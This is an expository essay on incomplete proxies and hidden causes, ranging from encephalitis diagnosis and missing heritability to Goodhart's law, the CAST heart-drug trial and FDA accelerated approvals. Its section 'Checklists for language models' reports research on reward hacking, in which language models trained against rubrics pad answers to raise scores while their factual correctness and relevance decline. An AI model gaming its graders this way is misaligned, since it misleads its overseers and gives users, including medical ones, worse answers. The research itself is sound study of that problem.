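In some patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, every test comes back negative. Clinical metagenomic sequencing lets doctors search for a cause without first guessing what it is. A laboratory reads millions of fragments of genetic material from the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, discards the human ones, and compares the rest with a database of known organisms.

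In one early case, a 14-year-old boy with a weakened immune system had fever and headaches for four months and then developed severe seizures. The usual tests, including a brain biopsy, found nothing. *Trends and Developments in the Detection of Pathogens in Central Nervous System Infections* describes how Michael Wilson and colleagues sequenced the boy's spinal fluid. Of 3,063,784 fragments, 475 came from *Leptospira*, a bacterium that antibiotics can kill, and treatment brought the infection under control.

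*Clinical Metagenomic Sequencing for Diagnosis of Meningitis and Encephalitis* (Wilson, Sample and colleagues, 2019) examined how often sequencing helps, using 204 seriously ill patients at eight American hospitals. Doctors diagnosed 58 infections in 57 of these patients. Sequencing alone found 13 of the infections, the hospitals' usual tests alone found 26, and both found 19. Seven of the 13 diagnoses made by sequencing alone guided treatment.

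Sequencing missed 26 of the 58 infections, more than the usual tests missed. Eleven of the 26 showed up only in tests for antibodies, which can remain after the organism has gone from the fluid. Doctors diagnosed another seven using samples from other parts of the body. In the remaining eight, the fluid contained too little of the organism to detect.

The usual tests found 45 infections and sequencing found 32, with 19 in common. The capture–recapture formula therefore gives a total of 45 × 32 / 19, or about 76 infections, which would mean that both methods missed about 18. But the formula requires the methods to be independent, and they are not. Infections with very few organisms are hard for both to detect, which lowers the estimate. Antibody tests do best on some infections that sequencing cannot find, which raises it.

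Benoit and colleagues (2024) analysed seven years of sequencing tests at the University of California, San Francisco, covering 4,828 samples from 2016 to 2023. The laboratory found organisms in 14.4% of them. Among the university's own patients, sequencing detected 63% of infections, compared with 46% for conventional tests that look directly for an organism in the spinal fluid. When the researchers counted only infections that those direct tests had diagnosed, sequencing detected 86%. The higher figure omits infections that doctors recognized from antibodies or from samples elsewhere in the body, so it is too favourable a guide for a patient with an unexplained illness.

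False positives vary more between laboratories. The San Francisco test was negative for 99.6% of patients without an infection. *A Retrospective Analysis of Metagenomic Next Generation Sequencing (mNGS) of Cerebrospinal Fluid* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covered 66 suspected cases in four Chinese hospitals and reported 8 false positives and 13 misses, or 71% specificity and 66% sensitivity. Because metagenomic sequencing reads everything in a sample, it also picks up stray DNA from skin and laboratory chemicals, and someone has to decide which organisms matter.

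Laboratories can measure how often a new test misses infections by including samples with known infections. Stentoft, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing in encephalitis diagnostics*, sequenced fluid from 17 patients with unexplained encephalitis alongside samples from 11 patients with already identified viral infections. If sequencing missed many of the 11 known infections, negative results in the other 17 patients would be weak evidence that they had no infection.

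Even a perfect sequencer would miss some causes. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, contain no DNA or RNA. The count of unexplained cases also included noninfectious ones, in which the patient's immune system attacked the brain. In 2007, researchers described a form of encephalitis in which antibodies attack a receptor on nerve cells. It has since explained many cases that doctors might once have attributed to an unidentified virus.

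### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in a known planet's motion, but only one of the proposed planets existed.

Uranus drifted from the positions Alexis Bouvard had published for it. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier took the planet's observed motion, subtracted the motion caused by the pull of the Sun and the known planets, and calculated where another planet would have to be to cause the rest. He sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place on the night he received the letter in 1846.

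Le Verrier then studied Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and the known planets could not account for all of that movement. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc per century by modern measurements, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unknown bodies inside Mercury's orbit were responsible. The same year, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported a small dark object crossing the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, was convinced, and announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan.

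Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, and several claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, predicts the extra movement in Mercury's orbit without another planet.

Astronomers had measured Mercury's motion correctly but used a flawed theory to calculate how much of it the known bodies explained. A gap between a measured value and a calculated one can come from an error in either.

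Later astronomers searched for a missing cause when the problem was an inaccurate measurement. They thought Neptune did not fully account for the motion of Uranus, and Percival Lowell began searching for a "Planet X" beyond Neptune. In 1930 the search led to Pluto, which turned out to be much too small to have the required effect. The supposed discrepancy disappeared after the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past Neptune in 1989 and provided a better figure for its mass.

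Before Galle looked through the telescope, the case for Neptune resembled the case for Vulcan. Each planet would have explained a real discrepancy under the best theory of the time, but only the Neptune prediction led to a planet that anyone could observe again the next night. Researchers who propose something to fill a gap therefore need evidence for it beyond the gap itself. Sequencing provided such evidence for rare variants, but they accounted for only part of the original gap in heritability.

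### How much heritability was really missing?

Manolio and colleagues had warned in 2009 that no set of variants could ever explain all of an inflated total. The highest estimates of heritability usually come from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share half of the variable part on average. The difference between how closely the two kinds of twin resemble each other should thus reflect half the effect of genes, and researchers double it:

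heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these are 0.65 and 0.45, heritability is 40%. But suppose that people treat identical twins more alike, and that this raises their correlation to 0.75. The estimate then jumps to 60%, although genes have no more effect than before.

Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem. Siblings share about half their variable DNA, but the exact share varies by chance, from 37% to 62% in one large sample. If pairs who share more DNA are also more alike, differences in upbringing are unlikely to be the reason, because chance determined how much DNA each pair shared. A related method uses both parents' DNA to isolate the same randomness among people from different families.

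The geneticist Sasha Gusev compares these methods with sequencing in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025). All three give an average heritability of about 30%, against 50–60% in twin studies of similar traits. Common variants account for roughly 85% of that 30%. With a twin estimate of 55%, the original gap between common variants and twin studies was about 30 percentage points, and rare variants fill about 5 of them. If Gusev is right, twin studies overestimated heritability by the other 25 points, five sixths of the gap.

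*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the dispute is still open. Even the estimates from relatives in the sequencing study are only about 60% as high as typical twin estimates. They are also low for traits such as white blood cell count, which it is hard to see how upbringing or choice of partner would distort. The post also reports a complaint that the Biobank's short intelligence test is unreliable, and that correcting for this would raise the estimate from relatives to about 55%. An unreliable test lowers the estimates from both relatives and sequencing, so it can make the total too small without creating a gap between them.

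Individual traits also complicate the average. *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* estimates the heritability of taking up smoking at 0.34, about twice the Biobank sequencing estimate of 0.17. The two samples differ, but a shared home can't easily explain a high estimate from siblings. The paper concludes that shared environments may have inflated earlier family estimates, but that heritability still exceeds what association studies have accounted for.

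Gusev's conclusion is more plausible for the average trait, because three methods with different weaknesses all give a low total heritability, but it doesn't carry over to every trait. For height, early sibling comparisons gave about 80%, much the same as twin studies, although the method that uses parents' DNA gave only 55% in Iceland. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much of the remaining gap comes from missing variants and how much from an overestimated total.

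### Unexpected signals

Some discoveries began with an unexpected signal. In 1896 the physicist Henri Becquerel was studying whether uranium salts gave off penetrating rays after exposure to sunlight. The weather turned cloudy, so he put the salts in a drawer with a photographic plate wrapped in black paper. When he developed the plate, he expected a faint image at most but found a strong one. He had discovered radioactivity, and photographic plates turned out to detect a larger class of causes than their users had thought.

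In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected a faint hiss with a radio antenna in New Jersey that remained after they had subtracted the noise they expected from the atmosphere, the ground and the antenna. It persisted wherever they pointed the antenna, and even after they removed pigeons that had been nesting inside. The hiss was radiation left over from the early universe. Most unexplained noise has an ordinary source, but they could tell this noise was different because they had carefully measured the ordinary sources first.

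Other discoveries came from examining familiar material with an instrument that works on a different principle. From 1979, the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw curved bacteria under the microscope in samples of stomach lining, where most doctors believed bacteria could not live. Warren and a colleague, Barry Marshall, tried to grow them, but nothing appeared in the two days before the laboratory normally threw the dishes away. Over the Easter holiday in 1982, some dishes stayed in the incubator longer, and colonies appeared. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach ulcers that do not come from painkillers such as aspirin. Doctors had long blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid, but now treat many of them with antibiotics.

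## Proxy metrics that leave out part of their target

A metric that leaves out part of its target can do more damage once people try to raise it, because they may take time and money away from the part it leaves out. A university department that rewards its members for publishing will probably get more papers, but its members may spend less time making each one original. By contrast, a metal detector does not affect the plastic it misses, and doctors who blamed ulcers on stress did not make *Helicobacter pylori* any more common by overlooking it.

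In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) uses the term "proxy failure" for cases in which pushing a proxy up eventually pushes the target down. Whether a proxy that leaves something out fails this way depends on what the omitted things compete with and how well things were going at the start.

### Subset proxies

Neth treats a target as depending on several features of the world. A subset proxy depends on only some of those features. Step count is a subset proxy for health. Swimming, sleep and smoking are its unmentioned features, because they matter to health but step count doesn't include them. They correspond to the classes of things a metal detector misses.

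Proxies can go wrong in other ways. An insurer might count every feature but weight some of them wrongly, such as by treating an hour of walking as equal to an hour of swimming when swimming does twice as much good. Or the insurer might use a merely correlated proxy, which shares no features with the target. If fit people tend to own expensive running shoes, the price of a customer's shoes is some guide to health, but it may stop being one if the insurer offers a discount for owning expensive shoes.

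A proxy that leaves nothing out can still do great harm if its weights are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a proxy that rewards a means as if it were an end. Suppose a prize is worth 20 points, preparing for it takes a day and loses 1 point, and whoever collects it must wait about 100 days before preparing again. Going for the prize each time is worthwhile. But if the proxy adds a point for each day of preparation instead of subtracting one, preparing every day and never collecting the prize maximizes the proxy score. This plan earns 1 point a day under the proxy, compared with about 0.2 for repeatedly collecting the prize, but it is the worst plan by the true measure.

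Someone who discovers that a proxy's weights are wrong can correct them. A subset proxy is harder to repair because it leaves out part of its target. For example, changing the weight for walking won't make a step counter measure sleep.

### Why the omitted features run down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed what happens when someone maximizes a subset proxy. Their model describes the world by a list of features. More of each feature is better, and each has a lower bound. Increasing any feature uses more of a fixed supply of resources, so the features cannot all increase indefinitely. A person who cares about all the features gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of them and does not depend on the others. The machine then moves between states that the resources allow until the proxy is as high as possible.

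They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one of these features were still above its bound. The machine could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, which would free some of the budget, because every feature uses some of it. The machine could then use the freed budget to increase a feature that the proxy does count, and the proxy would rise. So the proxy was not yet at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled.

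The proof assumes that features compete for shared resources. If keeping a feature that the proxy omits high used no resources, cutting it would free none for the features the proxy includes. But the proof does not require the included features to matter to the target, so, as Neth points out, it also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the target. For example, if the price of someone's running shoes is a proxy for their health, they could raise it by spending their whole food budget on shoes, at the expense of their health.

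Neth illustrates the result with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. The true value is x + y, and a state is affordable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before, so it pays to divide the budget evenly. In the best affordable state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. But suppose beauty is hard to measure, and someone maximizes happiness alone, starting from x = 3 and y = 3. One possible route is:

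| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units in the budget, so at first happiness can rise without any loss of beauty. After that, every gain in happiness requires a cut in beauty, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. Giving up the last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the proxy still goes up, so someone who looked only at the proxy would give it up.

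Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares must add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the four start at 2, 2, 5 and 8, totaling 17. If the ranking system keeps shifting resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, cutting the first two by the same percentage, the total can climb to about 19.7. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

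### When is the final state worse than the first?

Whether omitting a feature from a proxy does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, someone who starts from x = 2 and y = 2, with a true value of 4, and then maximizes happiness also ends at (4.25, 0). That is slightly better than the start, even though the proxy omits beauty, which fell to zero.

Sometimes leaving out part of the target does no harm. Neth gives another example in which x + y cannot exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true value.

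Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general condition under which optimizing a subset proxy turns out badly. Neth calls their condition Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that reach at least that level within the resource limits, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or push true value below that level.

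They prove that Compactness holds exactly when subset proxies can do unlimited harm. More precisely, for any subset proxy and any level of true value, full optimization will push the true value to that level or below, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough. If the states within the resource limit that are at or above the chosen level form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From there the optimizer can cut an unmentioned feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score above that of any state in the set. The states with the highest scores must therefore lie below the chosen level. If beauty could fall to −5 in Neth's example, maximizing happiness would lead to about (4.32, −5) and a true value of −0.68.

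Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. The example with happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness, yet maximizing happiness from (2, 2) leaves things slightly better, because beauty cannot fall below 0. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be.

Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it excludes any scale of value that has a floor. Suppose true value can never drop below 0. Then every feasible state has a value of at least 0, and without lower bounds the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But rescaling value can add a floor without changing how states rank. Neth does this by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve whose values stay between 0 and 1. Maximizing happiness still leads to (4.25, 0), and that state is still worse than (3, 3), but Compactness no longer holds.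 This objection is convincing, since whether a proxy makes things worse should not depend on how someone numbers the scale.

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that every feasible state with the highest true value have at least one feature the proxy omits above its lower bound. Fully optimizing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so under this condition it misses the best state.

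Actual Balance requires that some feature the proxy leaves out starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. When both hold, fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start.

Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance wherever the optimizer starts, since beauty is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6, because no feasible state without beauty has a true value above 4.25. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2), where the true value is 4.

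Neth measures the damage as proxy loss. Maximizing happiness yields about 2.4 less true value than the best state, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find and maximize the true value instead. Compared with the starting state, maximizing happiness loses 1.75 if the start is (3, 3) but gains 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. Anyone who applies it must already believe that losing the unmentioned feature would be worse than the present state, and that belief doesn't follow from the mathematics. Neth argues that the belief is often plausible, because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and there is some reason for the way things are. For instance, if a department's papers have some significance, it might be that no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance.

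*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, offers a reason to expect trade-offs in practice. It uses the old story in which Soviet planners judged factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If a factory had picked its mould at random, the nails might have been far too big, and a smaller mould would have produced more nails and better ones. But managers usually make improvements that have no drawbacks as soon as they notice them. Once no such improvements are left, they can raise the number of nails only by giving up something else, such as size or strength.

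The two starting points in Neth's example differ in the same way. The state (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20 units in the budget, while (2, 2) uses 8. Someone who starts with the whole budget in use can never become better off by maximizing happiness, because every such state already has a true value of at least 4.25. A crude target is therefore less risky in a wasteful organization than in one that already runs well, because in the wasteful one it may raise performance for a long time before anything else gets worse.

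### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, none of which requires the metric to leave out a feature of the goal:

| Variant | What breaks the link between metric and goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect luck or error | The highest step counts include some from faulty counters |
| Extremal | The usual relationship does not hold at extreme scores | Wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they can handle |
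| Causal | Someone's intervention changes how the metric and the goal are related | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything more |
| Adversarial | Other people use the metric for their own ends | Customers clip their step counters to their dogs |

A feature that the metric misses can contribute to several of these. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal with several causes, only some of which are related to the metric. If a missing cause varies like ordinary error, it adds noise and makes the regressional problem worse. If it doesn't, the result can be extremal, as in Neth's example. Starting from (3, 3), happiness is a good guide to true value while some budget is left. Once the budget runs out, each gain in happiness requires a loss of beauty that outweighs it.

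In adversarial cases, where people game a metric, its designers have often overlooked a cause of the metric rather than a cause of the goal. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The officials had not considered that breeding could increase the number of dead cobras.

Noise alone usually does less damage than a missed feature. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that if a metric equals the goal plus unrelated errors of roughly constant size, people should still maximize it, because the highest scores tend to combine a good result with a lucky error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for everyone does no harm. A step counter that adds 500 steps to every customer's total leaves their ranking unchanged.

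According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy stays useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, but it can become useless or harmful when extreme errors are more common. If one step counter in a thousand jams and reports a million steps, an insurer who accepts only customers with more than 100,000 steps a day will select people with broken counters, who are no healthier than average. A second counter would expose these errors, but it would not register swimming any better than the first.

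### Paying for part of a job

Economists had described a similar trade-off decades earlier, with an employee's effort in place of the budget. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some of them better than others. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how the hours are divided between preparing pupils for tests and developing their creativity. If the school asks for 20 hours of each, the teacher has no reason to refuse. But if the school adds a bonus for test scores and both tasks are equally tiring, the teacher gains by spending all 40 hours on test preparation. The school then pays more and loses the creative teaching it also wanted.

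Measuring the test scores better would not help, because the bonus would pull effort towards them just as strongly. Holmström and Milgrom can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their staff respond strongly to bonuses.

In a lecture reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström recommended weaker incentives for jobs that involve both quantity, which is easy to measure, and quality, which is harder. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another solution, splitting the job. One teacher could focus on mathematics scores and earn a bonus for them, while a colleague with other duties receives a flat salary.

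A flat salary works only if people will do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus, and splitting a job between people works only if its tasks can be fully separated. For example, a teacher who drills pupils for a mathematics test may put them off the subject, even if a colleague tries to interest them in it.

### Changing the proxy

If a fixed proxy eventually fails, people could replace it before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this idea into a procedure. They define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true value from putting a little more of the budget into it. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a small increase in happiness uses four times as much of the budget as the same increase in beauty. Beauty is therefore four times as sensitive, and moving some of the budget to it would raise the total.

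At each step, the procedure builds a new proxy from the most and least sensitive features and holds all the others constant. It converges to the best state, given Compactness and some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and cost functions.

Neth replies that people who could follow this procedure would hardly need a proxy. They would have to be able to measure every feature, because any of them may have to enter the proxy at some point, and they would also have to measure the true value to work out the sensitivities.

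Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the simpler rule of holding the unmentioned features constant. Someone who started from (3, 3) and kept beauty at 3 would stop at (3.58, 3), with a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible. This rule is good when people know what they need to protect. For example, a department can forbid its members to cut their teaching in order to publish more. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features, and people cannot write a rule to protect a feature they have not thought of.

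### Using several proxies

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends combining imperfect measures. For example, a university might judge its researchers by their conference invitations, accepted papers, funding, time spent on research and publications in leading journals. A researcher then has less to gain from pursuing any one of these at the expense of the others.

The theorem about unmentioned features also applies to a combined score, so maximizing the total still pushes anything missing from every measure to its lower bound. Manheim notes that researchers who need publications in leading journals benefit more from keeping their data for future papers than from publishing it. Adding funding and conference invitations to the score would still give them little reason to share the data.

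Manheim also suggests keeping the metrics secret, choosing them at random, or choosing them only after people have done the work. People who do not know which metric will count have less reason to distort any of them. However, these methods can reduce fairness and trust, since candidates for a permanent post may reasonably object to criteria they cannot see. The methods also protect a feature only if evaluators might choose a measure that covers it. If nobody can measure originality, researchers can safely neglect it even when the metrics are secret.

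### Stopping early

Neth's more modest strategy, "chill optimization," is to maximize the best available proxy until things start getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better proxy. People using it need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. On the route in the table, they would stop soon after the true value reached 6.58. The strategy limits the loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the true value may fall from the start.

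It can be hard to tell whether the true value is falling. If a department publishes more by neglecting its doctoral students, the damage may take years to appear. The true value may also fall for unrelated reasons, and people who blame the proxy would then give up something useful. Whoever decides when to stop has to judge the target without relying on the proxy, which is hard for managers who have come to treat a score as the thing it stands for.

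Developers of AI systems have their own version of early stopping, in which they limit how far training may move a model from its original behaviour. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how large that limit should be when the proxy is a model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers. With M comparisons and a limit of K, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

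√min(log M, K)

Raising K beyond about log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimizing the proxy. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as much data raises it only by a fixed amount. The model assumes that the comparisons reflect everything that matters, so the advice helps with a shortage of data but not with a feature that the people making the comparisons never consider.

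### Checklists for language models

Researchers who train language models disagree about how much of the damage from a flawed metric comes from omitting features and how much from combining them badly. To train a model on open-ended questions, developers often have another model mark its answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a model before and after such training on medical questions, using three leading AI models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while conciseness fell by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for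 including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the model improved on what the rubrics listed at the expense of what they left out, but call this evidence correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this reversal to how developers add up the points. If each item earns points separately, a model can make up for missing the one urgent piece of advice by adding reminders to drink water. Under this scoring, a model's coverage of the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers grouped the same items, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it, the score on the doctors' criteria rose to 34.9. That recovered about a third of the loss, so part of the damage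 came from how the items were combined. Omissions from the rubric may explain some of the rest, since no item penalized burying urgent advice under unrequested material. When the researchers also rewrote each group as a single requirement and added a rule against such failures, the score reached only 36.8.

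## Heart drugs, school tests and landmines: three incomplete proxies in practice

Doctors, school officials and deminers have all relied on proxies that miss part of their target, and in each field people later measured some of the consequences. The proxies failed for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one field may not work in another.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. They may feel nothing, but people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave such patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. Doctors could soon tell from a heartbeat recording whether the extra beats had become rarer, but not whether the drug had prevented a death.

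The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. The researchers first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and kept those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to treatment, as measured by the usual proxy.

In April 1989, the trial's safety board found 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped using those two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final totals, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. They break down as follows:

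| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The risk of death was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were caused by irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. Fainting, further heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the added risk. A doctor with a few dozen such patients could easily have blamed one or two extra deaths on the original heart attacks.

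### How a substitute outcome can mislead

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate outcome; here, the count of extra beats was a surrogate for survival. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, describe the target as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives."

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published a set of causal diagrams showing when a surrogate is reliable. In the ideal case, the disease affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the outcome, and the treatment works only by changing the surrogate. Any improvement in the surrogate then improves the outcome.

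The other diagrams show how this can go wrong. The surrogate may be only a by-product of the disease. Smoking stains people's fingers and gives them lung cancer, but scrubbing off the stains doesn't prevent cancer. The disease may also harm patients by several routes, only one of which passes through the surrogate. A treatment that blocks that route does some good, but less than the change in the surrogate would lead doctors to expect.

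A treatment can also help without changing the surrogate. For example, a trial that judged exercise by step counts would wrongly reject swimming. Finally, a treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process, and these may be harmful without affecting the surrogate.

A simple model covers all these cases:

total effect on the outcome = a × b + c

Here a is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, b is the effect on the outcome of changing the surrogate by one unit, and c is the treatment's effect on the outcome by all other routes. A trial that measures only the surrogate estimates a. For a by-product such as stained fingers, b is zero. For swimming, a is zero and c is the whole benefit.

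Suppose, in an invented example, that a patient's yearly risk of death is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each extra heartbeat per hour. With 30 extra beats an hour, the risk is 5%. A drug cuts the extra beats to 5 an hour, which should lower the risk by 2.5 points, but it also adds 6 points through a separate effect. The risk rises to 8.5%.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. In the example, the number of extra beats perfectly predicts which patients are at greatest risk, both among those taking the drug and among those not taking it. A strong correlation within each group therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is safe for comparing the groups.

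The deaths in the heart trial show the drugs' total effect, but not how much of it came from suppressing the extra beats. Suppressing them may have helped a little, or the beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. In either case, the drugs' other effects did more harm than the drugs did good.

### How far the heart trial applies

The researchers wrote in 1991 that they did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) reports a later explanation that scars and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts made the drugs dangerous. About eight in ten patients had joined the trial soon after a heart attack. Only 19% had undergone bypass surgery, and another 19% had undergone a procedure to open an artery from within.

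The article argues that doctors then drew too broad a lesson. Guidelines warned against flecainide and related drugs for people with many other kinds of structural heart disease, although the trial had not included them. Researchers also left these patients out of later trials, so little evidence accumulated on whether the drugs harm them.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) describes more reassuring results in children. In one study, none of 175 children on flecainide had a cardiac arrest during follow-up. Only 20 of them had been born with heart defects, though, and no arrests among 20 children is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to about 14%. A larger analysis included 229 children on flecainide who had heart defects or diseased heart muscle, and 3.0% of them had a cardiac arrest. After adjustment for differences between the children, the risk was no higher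 than with other rhythm drugs. That comparison doesn't show whether any of the drugs was safer than no drug.

These criticisms concern which patients should avoid flecainide. They don't make the count of extra beats a reliable proxy, because it failed in the patients doctors were using it for.

### Why researchers still use surrogates

Trials that count deaths can require thousands of patients. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death from 5% to 4%. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same treatment shifts a blood measurement by half its standard deviation (a measure of spread), about 63 patients in each group are enough for the same chance. DeMets and colleagues add that many factors besides the treatment affect how patients feel and how long they live, which makes a treatment's effect on these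 outcomes smaller and harder to detect.

Patients may also die while waiting for a long trial to end. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore offers accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases. This approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate, such as whether tumours shrink, but requires further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) followed up these decisions. From 2013 to 2023 the FDA granted 129 accelerated approvals, each for one use of one cancer drug, and 46 had more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of those 46 (63%) to regular approval. But only 43% of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in confirmatory trials, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't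 prove survival benefit*. That is 20 approvals, so the FDA must have converted at least nine without such evidence.

The other 57% are not all failures, because some trials were unfinished and others measured only another surrogate. Of the drugs that gained regular approval, 40% did so because patients lived longer and 44% because of progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies. A drug can delay growth without prolonging life, so for that 44% the FDA largely replaced one proxy with another.

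Liu, one of the study's researchers, explains why there may never be better evidence in an article by RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation. Once a drug has regular approval, the FDA cannot ask for further trials under the accelerated programme, and the company has little reason to risk a negative result by running one.

In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), the researcher Tibau Martorell says that companies or the FDA eventually withdraw 15% to 20% of drugs with accelerated approval after confirmatory trials show no clinical benefit. She also says that most confirmatory trials still rely on surrogates, many of them unvalidated. Research published in December 2025 on accelerated cancer approvals and their cost to Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, found no overall survival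 benefit in more than half of cases. A few drugs accounted for most of the years of life gained.

Those few drugs are the best argument for the programme. Several drugs with accelerated approval prolonged life, and patients received them sooner than if the FDA had waited for proof. Delay harms the patients such drugs would help, even when most of the drugs on offer turn out to add little.

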